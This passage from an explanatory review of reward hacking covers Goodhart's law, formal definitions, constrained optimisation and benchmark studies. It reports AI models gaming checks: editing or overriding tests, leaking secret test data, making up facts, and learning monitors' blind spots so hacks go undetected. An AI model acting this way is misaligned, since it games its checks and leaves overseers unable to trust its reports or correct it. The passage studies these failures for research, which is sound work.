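Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits differ from the reference policy's. If the gain in proxy return is larger than the square-root term, the true return must also have risen. A policy that gets its gain by doing familiar things better passes this test easily, but one that does something the reference policy almost never does may fail even with a large gain.

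Like Skalse and colleagues, they need a true reward. The language model had none, so they used a larger reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) as a stand-in. They did not train a policy on this stand-in for comparison because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation.

### When the definitions disagree

The two-action example shows exactly where these approaches part. In it, a policy's proxy return is $0.6 + 0.4p$ and its expected cost is $p$. Suppose the designers can put a number on the harm of one violation. Call it $\lambda$, and let the true return be the proxy return minus $\lambda$ times the cost:

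$$J_{\text{true}} = 0.6 + 0.4p - \lambda p = 0.6 + (0.4 - \lambda)\,p$$

The proxy return always rises with $p$. The true return also rises if $\lambda < 0.4$, stays flat if $\lambda = 0.4$, and falls if $\lambda > 0.4$. So the pair is hackable exactly when $\lambda > 0.4$.

When $\lambda = 0.3$, a policy that always hacks has a true return of 0.7, and a policy that always makes progress has 0.6. The pair of reward functions is unhackable, so there is no reward hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition. There is none under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition either, because no reference policy could have a true return above 0.7. Yet at $\rho = 0.8$ and $v = 0.1$, the policy that always hacks meets both conditions of Definition 3.3.

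Which answer is right depends on what the constraint was for. If a violation means a few wasted minutes, 0.3 may be a fair measure of the harm, in which case calling the policy a reward hacker is a false alarm. If a violation means something the designers would never accept in exchange for engagement, 0.3 understates the harm, and the "true return" in this calculation doesn't reflect what they want. The two-part definition doesn't settle the question because it takes the constraint as given and doesn't include how harmful a violation is.

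The example has too few actions to test Laidlaw and colleagues' definition at larger values of $\lambda$. With only two actions, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 1 or −1 under any reference policy that uses both. Above $\lambda = 0.4$ the correlation is −1, so the proxy fails their first condition and no policy can count as reward hacking. Adding a third action, "idle", with no reward and no cost, fixes this. The reference policy idles half the time, makes progress 45 percent of the time and hacks 5 percent of the time. The table classifies the policy that always hacks.

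| Harm $\lambda$ | Its true return | True return of reference policy | Pair hackable? | Below the reference policy? | Reward hacking by the two-part definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.305 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.29 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At $\lambda = 0.8$ the correlation under the reference policy is about 0.85, so both of Laidlaw and colleagues' conditions hold. Their bound guarantees that the true return falls by no more than 0.28 standard deviations, close to the actual fall of 0.27.

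The idle action also makes the pair hackable at $\lambda = 0.3$, as the theorem for stochastic policies predicts. A tutor that switches from always making progress to hacking 62 percent of the time and idling otherwise raises its proxy return from 0.6 to 0.62 and lowers its true return from 0.6 to 0.434. But a good optimiser would go on to the policy that always hacks, which has the highest true return available at this $\lambda$, so maximising the proxy also maximises the true return even though the pair is hackable.

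The middle row depends on the choice of reference policy, because a hacking policy can more easily look like an improvement over a reference policy that idles often. Suppose the tutor had idled only 10 percent of the time before training, made progress 85 percent of the time and hacked 5 percent. At $\lambda = 0.6$ its true return would have been 0.53. A policy that always hacks has a true return of 0.40, so it would count as reward hacking.

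These definitions are therefore useful at different times. Before training, designers can ask whether a proxy might mislead an optimiser, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that almost any realistic proxy might. After training, a researcher with some access to the true reward can check whether the policy is worse than what it replaced. The two-part definition needs no true reward to identify a policy that gets high reward while violating stated constraints, but it can't establish whether anyone is worse off.

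### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975, Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a reformulation by Keith Hoskin that Marilyn Strathern made popular in 1997, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025).

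Goodhart's law is about how reliable a measure is. When a measure stops being reliable, that doesn't show that the thing it measured has become bad, which depends on how the measure failed. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a measure can fail, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the differences.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone will get players who are worse than their height suggests, because skill also matters. They will probably still be better than players drafted at random. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest variant to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount the score.

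In extremal Goodhart, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy tracked the true goal. The blocked on-ramps are an example, because average speed was a good guide to commuting times in the situations human drivers create, and human drivers rarely park on a ramp indefinitely. This variant is harder to anticipate because it does not appear in ordinary data.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores. A language model can then raise its score by writing longer answers that are no better. Encouragement in the simulated tutoring course is similar, since it raises engagement but not mastery.

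In the remaining variant, adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately games the proxy. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) treats all four variants as ways a metric fails once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left the adversarial variant out of its experiments on the grounds that the models were not yet capable of it, and warned that the measured trends might break down once models were capable.

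### What a high score implies about true value

In a simple model, half of a high proxy score reflects true value on average. Let the proxy score be the true value plus an error, where the two are independent standard normal variables. If a policy scores 4, its expected true value is 2, because the true value and the error have the same distribution and so contribute equally on average.

A score of 4 overstates the expected true value of 2, which is regressional Goodhart, but 2 is still two standard deviations above average. Given that score, the true value has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the chance that it is below average is only about 0.2 percent. In this model a higher score always means a higher expected true value, and a researcher who took a score of 4 as a sign of misalignment would reject some of the best policies.

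Majka and El-Mhamdi work out the normal case without assuming independence. If the true value has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, then for a high score $m$ the expected true value is about

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$ the fraction is one half, as before. They also show that, among scores above a threshold, the correlation between score and true value shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. With these numbers and a threshold of 10, the correlation is about 0.14. So the measure stops being a good measure, in line with Goodhart's law, but selecting for high scores still raises the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart.

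Their result assumes that the true value varies more than the error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. If $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, for example, the error is large and tends to be highest where the true value is low. The fraction is then −0.25, so higher scores predict lower true values, and a score of 4 implies an expected true value of −1. This requires a particular relationship between the error and the true value, which cannot be detected from the score alone.

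The shape of the error's distribution also matters. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value, given a score above a threshold, returns to its ordinary average as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without bound.

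In one example of the heavy-tailed case, the true value is standard normal, with mean 0, and the error exceeds any $x \ge 1$ with probability $1/x^3$. An error above 10 then has a probability of 1 in 1,000, while a true value above 10 has a probability of less than 1 in $10^{23}$, so a score above 10 is almost certainly due to a large error. The expected true value is about 1.1 for scores above 4, about 0.3 for scores above 10, and about 0.03 for scores above 100. Moderate selection therefore raises the expected true value, but harder selection gradually brings it back towards 0. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports the same pattern as a negative correlation between measure and goal among the top scores, when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

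Even in this case, the true value falls only to the average. The extreme score is uninformative, so a policy with a score of 100 is about as good as one picked at random. The true value can fall below average only if the error depends on it, as in the example with the negative fraction. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed example in which high errors occur with low true values, and there the expected true value falls to the lowest possible level.

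To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. They don't find this reassuring, because the error is unlikely to be independent of the true value. In one of their counterexamples, the true value is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre answers (true value between −1 and 1) and is zero for all others. Neither the true value nor the error is heavy-tailed, yet the expected true value among the very highest scores is zero, because those scores come from mediocre answers with large positive errors. They suggest that some dependence between error and true value explains why true reward fell under optimisation in earlier experiments with language models.

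### How often true return falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how common such falls are. They generated small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. In each, they drew two random rewards, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimised each proxy under increasing pressure and recorded the true return. They counted a Goodhart drop if the true return ended below its earlier peak.

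Optimising an imperfect proxy as hard as possible brought the true return down from its peak in 19.3 percent of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points in total. This figure is not an estimate of how often designers' proxies fail, since no designer would make a proxy by blending in a random reward. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimisation led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, but that rate also depends on how the proxies were chosen, since the researchers built them by hand to study misspecification.

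Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. The visit counts that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and optimisation moves through it in the direction of the proxy. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, both returns rise at first. When the path hits a face, it has to turn along it. The proxy return keeps rising after the turn, but the true return may fall. Each later turn can also cause a drop, and the risk is lower when the proxy is closer to the true reward.

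This suggests stopping early. Given an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, Karwowski and colleagues can calculate a stopping point that rules out any drop in true reward, and in their experiments it prevented every drop. It also gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within that limit might start to fall.

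### Why optimisation finds the constraints nobody priced

None of this explains why a reward-hacking policy should be breaking constraints in particular. Constrained optimisation provides the link. In the two-action example, suppose designers allow an expected cost of up to $d$, between 0 and 1. The best policy uses the whole budget and hacks with probability $d$, so the constrained optimum is

$$J^{*}(d) = 0.6 + 0.4d$$

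The slope, 0.4, is the constraint's multiplier, which is the extra return the best policy gains for each extra unit of violation the budget allows. An agent trained on the proxy without the constraint is in effect rewarded 0.4 per violation. Whenever a multiplier is positive, violating the constraint makes more reward available, so an agent can learn to violate it just by seeking reward.

This is the same 0.4 that $\lambda$ had to exceed for the pair to be hackable. Each violation adds 0.4 to the proxy return and does $\lambda$ of harm, which the proxy leaves out. More generally, if a change of policy raises the proxy return by $\Delta J$ and the expected cost by $\Delta C$, it lowers the true return whenever $\lambda \, \Delta C > \Delta J$. The worst constraints to leave out are therefore those with a positive multiplier and a harm much larger than that multiplier. A constraint with a multiplier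 of zero matters less, because an optimiser gains nothing by breaking it.

The multiplier also explains why a 50-point penalty failed to stop the vacuum cleaner from ejecting its dirt. Each ejection allowed another sweep worth 100 points, so the multiplier was 100, and the penalty had to exceed that to work. But to set a high enough penalty, designers would have to know how much the best cheating policy earns, and a better learning algorithm may find one that earns more.

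A similar problem arises when the reward omits a goal altogether. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), as summarised by Skalse and colleagues, proved that optimising a proxy that depends on only some of the features in the true reward can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. The result assumes that each feature has decreasing marginal utility, meaning each additional unit adds less value, and that each further increase in one feature requires giving up more of the others.

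A 60-minute tutoring session illustrates the mechanism, though it is simpler than their model. The tutor divides the time between $e$ minutes of enjoyable chat and $m$ minutes of lessons. The true value to the designers is $\ln e + \ln m$, but the proxy includes only $\ln e$.

| Minutes of chat | Minutes of lessons | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 2.30 | 6.21 |
| 30 | 30 | 3.40 | 6.80 |
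| 59 | 1 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| 59.9 | 0.1 | 4.09 | 1.79 |

At first, more chat raises both the proxy and the true value. Beyond 30 minutes, the true value falls, and it keeps falling without limit as lesson time approaches zero. The last 0.9 minutes of chat greatly reduce the true value, but an optimiser still adds them because they raise the proxy by 0.01.

A constraint can substitute for the missing goal. If the tutor must spend at least 20 minutes on lessons, it maximizes the proxy with 40 minutes of chat, and the true value is 6.68, close to the maximum. Cutting lessons by a minute from there would raise the proxy by about 0.025 and lower the value of the lessons by about 0.05. The tutor therefore still has an incentive to break the limit, and a policy that does so will have both a high return and a recorded violation, the two things Definition 3.3 requires.

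Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained reinforcement learning "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward to specifying constraints. The objection is partly right in this example. The minimum doesn't have to be precise, since any minimum between 10 and 50 minutes of lessons keeps the true value at 6.21 or more. But someone has to notice that lessons need a minimum, and the designers forgot about lessons when they wrote the reward.

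## Why high reward alone does not show reward hacking

If a very high score were enough to show that a policy is reward hacking, nobody would need to write down constraints. The argument that it is enough goes like this:

1. The reward is an imperfect measure of what the designers want.
2. Policies can exploit imperfect rewards.
3. This policy earns a very high reward.
4. So this policy is exploiting the reward.

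The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. The first is true of nearly every reward in use, the vacuum cleaner example shows that the second is true, and anyone can check the third from the score. But the first two hold for every policy trained on the reward, including one that does the job perfectly and one that has learned nothing, so they give no reason to suspect this particular policy. Only its high score distinguishes it, and good policies also score high. Designers usually pick a reward because doing the job well tends to raise it.

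Inferring reward hacking from high reward requires the premise that honest policies (those that don't hack) rarely or never score as high. This is true for some tasks and false for others. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) includes a task where it is false. A small language model answers medical questions from patients, and half of the questions hint at a wrong diagnosis. An answer receives a reward of 1.0 if it agrees with a physician's answer, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. The model learned to agree with the patients' wrong guesses, which Wong and colleagues count as reward hacking, although a correct answer would have received twice the reward. A full score on this task is therefore a sign that the answer is not a hack.

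### A thousand training runs

Suppose a laboratory trains 1,000 policies, and 100 of them hack the reward. Of those 100, 90 percent reach the top score, but so do 40 percent of the other 900.

| | Top score | Lower score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 450 top scorers, or 20 percent, are hacking. A hacking policy is more than twice as likely as an honest one to reach the top score, but there are nine times as many honest policies.

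A top score is still evidence of reward hacking. Before the laboratory sees the score, the chance that a given policy hacks is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. A top score multiplies those odds by 90/40, or 2.25, which raises them to 1 to 4, or a 20 percent chance. The laboratory therefore has good reason to look at its top scorers first.

The rule "top score means hacking" classifies policies poorly, though. It is right about the 90 hacking policies with top scores and the 540 honest ones with lower scores, which together make up 63 percent of all policies. Calling every policy honest would be right 90 percent of the time, although it would catch no hacks. A laboratory that followed the top-score rule would also discard all 360 honest policies that reached the top score.

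A high score can be strong evidence of hacking if honest policies rarely reach it. Suppose that 60 of 100 hacking policies score above some threshold, but only 9 of 900 honest ones do. Then about 87 percent of the policies above the threshold are hacking. This argument is defensible because it uses a known rate at which honest policies score that high. Goodhart's law doesn't provide that rate, since a measure can become less reliable at the top while higher scores still go with better policies. To find the rate, the laboratory has to sort a sample of its runs into hacking and honest using some test other than the score.

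### Returns that no feasible policy can reach

In one case the score settles the matter by itself. A return above the constrained optimum, $J^{*}$, gives a policy away. The proof takes two lines:

- By the definition of $J^{*}$, every feasible policy has $J(\pi) \le J^{*}$.
- So a policy with $J(\pi) > J^{*}$ is not feasible, which means that it breaks at least one constraint.

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves as a lemma that any policy with a higher return than the best policy that satisfies the constraint must violate it. The paper calls such policies "tempting" because they are rewarding but unsafe. They are one of the main difficulties in safe reinforcement learning, which trains policies under constraints. If a problem has no tempting policies, the designers can ignore the constraint and maximise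 the reward, since some policy that satisfies the constraint already has the highest possible return.

Whether a problem has tempting policies depends on the budget. With a budget of zero ejections, the vacuum cleaner's constrained optimum is 100 points, so the 400-point policy is tempting. If the budget is raised to three ejections, the 400-point policy becomes feasible and the problem no longer has any tempting policies.

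Liu and colleagues use the lemma to design an attack. The attacker cannot change the agent or its environment, but can slightly distort what the agent observes, as a faulty sensor would. The attacker picks the distortions that bring the agent the most reward, rather than ones that make it fail. If the agent already follows the best feasible policy, any gain in return puts it above $J^{*}$, so by the lemma it must be breaking a constraint. Liu and colleagues call this attack stealthy because it raises the reward, whereas a sudden drop might alert someone. An operator who knew $J^{*}$ would recognize a return above it as a sign that the agent was breaking a constraint.

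The lemma is about expected returns, but researchers only have averages over a limited number of runs. In the two-action tutoring example with a budget of 0.1, the constrained optimum is 0.64, and a policy that hacks 10 percent of the time is feasible. Over ten episodes, that policy has about a 26 percent chance of hacking two or more times, which would put its average return above 0.64. With a budget of zero, this can't happen in the example, because a policy that never hacks earns exactly 0.6 every time.

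Conversely, a policy can break a constraint and still have a return below $J^{*}$. For example, a tutor that hacks half the time and idles the other half earns 0.5, which is less than an honest tutor's 0.6.

The larger problem is that the constrained optimum, $J^{*}$, is rarely known. Calculating it means solving the whole task under its constraints, which would leave little need to train an agent. Researchers usually have only the best score that any feasible policy has reached so far. This is a lower bound on $J^{*}$, so a policy can exceed it without violating the constraints. Olukola and Rahimi's constrained tutor earned 64.42. If a new tutor with the same reward function earned 70, it might have found a way around the constraints, or it might simply teach better than the first one.

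An upper bound on $J^{*}$ does work, and it can be much easier to find. The room in the vacuum example holds 100 grams of dirt, so a machine that never dumps what it has collected can collect at most 100 grams. Designers can tell that a score of 400 requires some trick without knowing the best route around the furniture. They can often get bounds like this by counting what is available, such as the items to deliver or the minutes in a session. However, such a bound only catches policies that exceed it, so it would miss a machine that collects 60 grams, dumps 30 and collects those again for a score of 90.

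### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a set of programming tasks on which the best honest score is zero. The tasks come from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) and SWE-bench (bugs in real software projects). Each task has a written specification and tests that check the program. Zhong and colleagues had a language model change the tests so that they contradict the specification. In the "one-off" version, the model changes one expected answer. For example, a function that counts the numbers in a certain range has to return three when the correct count is two. In the "conflicting" version, the model keeps the correct test and adds a second one that requires a different answer for the same input.

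The models had instructions to follow the specification where it conflicts with the tests, and not to modify the tests. A model that obeys will fail the tests, so any model that passes has broken its instructions. In this setup, the pass rate therefore measures both reward and cheating.

GPT-5, released in 2025, passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined equality so that every comparison was true. One program counted how often it had been called and gave a different answer the second time.

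A high pass rate on the original benchmarks does not show that a model cheated, because an honest program can pass the tests. Results from Zhong and colleagues suggest that ordinary scores are also a poor measure of a model's willingness to cheat. They tried four versions of the instructions on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the conflicting tasks with the loosest version and 1 percent with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On the original, solvable tasks, the four versions made no statistically significant difference to the scores.

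In another experiment, letting models submit several times and see which tests had failed raised their average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent and their cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 percent. A researcher who saw only the first increase could not tell how much of it, if any, came from cheating.

The claim that every pass is a violation holds only if the altered tests are impossible. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test against the original correct solution and against an empty one, and removed the task if either passed. This removed 8.8 percent of the tasks with one-off changes and 3.4 percent of those with conflicting ones. They did not run this check for LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for it.

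Even the check on SWE-bench shows only that one correct solution fails, but another might pass. One of the paper's examples comes close to allowing this. The task is to fix an error message so that it names a missing attribute instead of the property that tried to access it. The altered tests require a message that matches both names. A message that named the missing attribute and also mentioned the property would pass both the original and altered tests, and a programmer could arguably write one in good faith. A few such cases would not explain a pass rate of 76 percent, but they mean that a very low rate, such as 1 or 2 percent, could include some honest passes.

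### What mislabelling costs

Researchers often want to identify reward hacking during training so they can penalise it. If they mislabel good work as reward hacking, they penalise that too. Wong and colleagues saw this effect in their training runs.

The main experiment trains Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve programming problems in Python. An answer earns a reward of 0.5 if the code compiles and another 3.0 if it passes the tests, which run inside a function called run_tests. The model can exploit a loophole by including its own run_tests in its answer. This function replaces the real one, and the model can write it to pass any code. An answer counts as reward hacking if it passes the model's version of the tests but would fail the real ones. Without any countermeasure, all ten training runs on the standard problems ended in reward hacking.

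A hack and a correct solution both earn 3.5. Suppose full marks counted as proof of hacking and triggered the 3.0-point penalty that Wong and colleagues normally use. Hacks and correct solutions would then both earn 0.5, which wrong answers that compile already earn. The penalty would remove the incentive to solve the problem along with the incentive to hack.

A separate check on the code avoids this, even if the check makes mistakes. Wong and colleagues tested several large language models as judges of whether an answer was a hack. On answers collected before monitored training, one of them, Kimi K2.5, caught 87 percent of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.7 percent of the other answers. A check that accurate, applied to the 450 top scorers in the invented example, would flag about 78 hacking policies and 17 honest ones. Hacking policies would make up 82 percent of those flagged, compared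 with 20 percent of all the top scorers.

To measure the effect of wrong labels, Wong and colleagues randomly flipped some of the correct labels, so that 90, 70 or 50 percent were right. The expected rewards depend on the fraction $a$ of labels that are right. If all the code compiles and the model solves 35 percent of the problems it honestly attempts, which is about the rate when hacking starts to rise sharply, a hack earns $3.5 - 3a$ on average. An honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3 \times 0.35 - 3(1 - a)$, where the last term is the penalty for false accusations.

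| Labels that are right | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |

Wong and colleagues give the figures for 90 percent, and the other rows follow from the same formulas. If the model solves a fraction $s$ of the problems, honest work earns more reward only when the fraction of correct labels, $a$, is greater than $1 - s/2$. At a solve rate of 35 percent, more than 82.5 percent of the labels must be right, and at 20 percent, more than 90 percent must be. Wrong labels therefore do the most harm on hard problems, where honest attempts seldom succeed and so earn little reward to offset the penalties.

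In the experiment, the model performed better after training when more of the labels were right. Wong and colleagues measured performance as the share of problems the model solved after they closed the loophole, so the model could not improve its score by hacking.

Labels with random errors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time did as well as or better than realistic monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Realistic monitors make mistakes that follow a pattern, and the model can learn the pattern. One judge tended to miss hacks that came with an explanation after the code. Such explanations appeared in 5 percent of hacks by models trained without a monitor and in 29 percent of hacks by models trained against that judge. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were both about 85 percent accurate as judges before training, but models trained under Qwen3 235B solved 12.7 percent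 of the problems, while those trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 percent.

Labeling every solution that gets full marks as reward hacking produces the worst pattern of errors in this environment, because every correct solution becomes a false positive. Randomly flipped labels still classify most correct solutions correctly.

False positives from a monitor can also make a model stop solving problems. In one run, a monitor penalised answers in proportion to how suspicious they looked, and nearly all the answers it flagged were legitimate. At around step 250, the model stopped solving the problems and began to write short, valid programs that did nothing useful, such as one that just returned its input. These programs earned the 0.5 points for compiling and received almost no penalty. Such collapses occurred in only 12 of 670 runs, and two of those 12 had other causes. But they occurred in 40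 percent of the runs in which the penalty was both proportional and twice the usual size.

In another run, the model never hacked during training, but the monitor flagged about 60 percent of its answers at the start. By the end, the monitor flagged almost none, partly because the model's internal activity had shifted in the direction that the monitor classified as not hacking. This shift would also make a later hack harder to detect.

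All of these results come from one small model with a loophole that the researchers built and could label exactly. The size of the effects may well differ in larger models. The arithmetic of the penalties depends only on how often the model solves the problems and how often the labels are right, not on the model's size.

### High scores that need a second measurement

A high score does not prove good work either. Wong and colleagues also trained the model to write one-paragraph biographies, rewarding the number of facts, the share of them that were true, and the quality of the writing. When they doubled the weight on the number of facts, the model made facts up. Measured with the original, equal weights, its total score rose from 0.96 before training to 1.46, higher than the 1.25 of a model trained under their best judge. But the share of its facts that checked out against Wikipedia fell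 from 23 to 11 percent, compared with 32 percent for the lower-scoring model.

The trained agents in Osei's cleaning grid are a simpler case. One agent learned without a penalty, and the other lost 2 points for each unit of cost. Both finished with a sensor reading of 23 out of 24, but the first covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin, while the second delivered two and covered none.

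(The published figures don't quite fit together. The sensor starts at 20, and the first agent's reported total gain is 2, which would give 22. A difference of one point would hardly have exposed it.)

The costs were 2 for the first agent and 1 for the second, which was still carrying a patch when time ran out. With a budget of zero, both agents break the constraint, and the second also counts as reward hacking if 23 is a high score. With a budget of 1, only the first agent breaks it. Someone has to decide how much cost is acceptable. The experiment is only weak evidence that the penalty caused the improvement, because the second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Both agents also learned on a single layout.

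The same problem affects tests of the most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a human would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing, not the time the model spends working.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same testing software. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

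METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves two and fails three without cheating, and passes the other five by cheating. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 40 percent if the cheated tasks are left out, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above 50 percent, so tasks of this length would fall within the model's time horizon only if cheating counted as success.

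Testers who count cheating as success judge the model by its score alone. The lowest estimate is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and the highest would be nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this range to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

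The standard method can also mismeasure ability. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours would be too low. If METR missed some of the cheating, those attempts counted as successes, and the figure is too high. Leaving out the cheated tasks avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

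METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of what the model can do. It instead used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks.

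## Why a broken constraint alone is not enough, and whether it must produce the reward

The definition requires high reward as well as a broken constraint because policies break constraints for different reasons, and some gain nothing by it. Dropping the reward condition would make the definition simpler, since nobody would have to decide how much return counts as high, but it would also count these policies as reward hacking.

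*MC-CPO* includes a tutor like this. Its simulated student has five steps to learn five concepts in a fixed order. At each step the tutor can choose "hack", which earns 1 and teaches nothing, or teach any concept the student is ready for, which earns 0.6. A lesson on a new concept works 80 percent of the time. Olukola and Rahimi trained a tutor on the reward alone and blocked "hack" when they tested it.

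The blocked tutor had a discounted return of 2.94, the total from earning 0.6 at every step. A separate cost counts the steps at which the tutor earns reward but the student learns nothing. This cost can reach 4.90 after discounting, and the blocked tutor's was 3.63. It would be about 0.98 for a tutor that always taught the next new concept, because one lesson in five fails, and about 3.90 for a tutor that taught the first concept repeatedly. So the blocked tutor seems to have spent most of its time on things the student already knew. It earned no extra reward by doing this, since good lessons would also have earned 2.94.

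This tutor needs a different remedy from one that hacks. Suppose the designers add a bonus for each concept the student learns and retrain the tutors. Any bonus above zero gives the blocked tutor a reason to prefer new material. The bonus has to be more than 0.5 to make an unblocked tutor give up hacking, because it must make up a difference of 0.4 and a lesson works only 80 percent of the time.

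Agents also break rules through carelessness. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 40 office tasks in which a performance target conflicts with a legal, ethical or safety rule. A panel of other models scored each run from 0 to 5. Scores up to 2 cover safe, self-corrected and negligent runs, and scores of 3 or more mean an intentional violation.

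Llama-4-Maverick intentionally violated a rule in 16.2 percent of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 21.2 percent, yet Llama-4-Maverick had the worse average score, 1.68 compared with 0.71. Even if all of Llama-4-Maverick's intentional violations got the maximum score of 5, its other runs averaged at least 1. GPT-5.5's other runs averaged at most 0.1. Llama-4-Maverick was therefore often careless when it was not cheating, while GPT-5.5 almost never was. A count of all broken rules would not show this difference, which matters because a careless model may need more skill, while a cheating one needs different incentives.

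An agent that is still exploring breaks rules by chance. The reward condition usually, but not always, excludes such agents. In the two-action tutoring example, an untrained tutor that chooses "hack" or "progress" with equal probability has a return of 0.8 and a violation norm of 0.5, so it counts as reward hacking at $\rho = 0.8$ and $v = 0.1$. If the tutor can also idle and picks among the three actions at random, its return drops to 0.53 and it counts as an unsafe failure. The condition works better in realistic tasks, where random behaviour rarely gets a high return.

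### Failed attempts to cheat

The reward condition also excludes agents that try to cheat and fail. This exclusion is harder to defend, because whether an attempt succeeds may depend more on the grader than on the agent.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long software projects for AI agents, is an extreme case. Of 1,300 runs, 13.8 percent included at least one action that looked like an exploit, and 10.2 percent ended with the agent handing in work that contained a clear bypass of the checks. None of these 132 bypasses earned any reward, because the benchmark's defences caught them all. If each run counts separately, the two-part definition finds no reward hacking at all. Yet GPT-5.5 handed in a bypass in 26.0 percent of its 200 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 percent, and anyone choosing between the two models would want to know that. With a weaker grader, some of the same runs would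 have counted as hacks. (The perfect record covers only bypasses that the audit identified. One that fooled both the defences and the audit would look like an honest success.)

*OWE-Bench* (2026), another engineering benchmark, found reward hacking attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3 percent). Eight of them earned some reward. One agent tried to brute-force the seeds that generated the hidden test data but never found them. Others submitted stored copies of public designs, which scored little above the baseline. Setting the eight scores to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

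The attempts therefore don't matter for checking whether the leaderboard is right, but all 38 matter for predicting what these agents would do with a less careful grader. Benchmarks should record attempts and successes separately, as *SWE-Marathon* and *Incident-Arena* do, so that readers can answer both questions.

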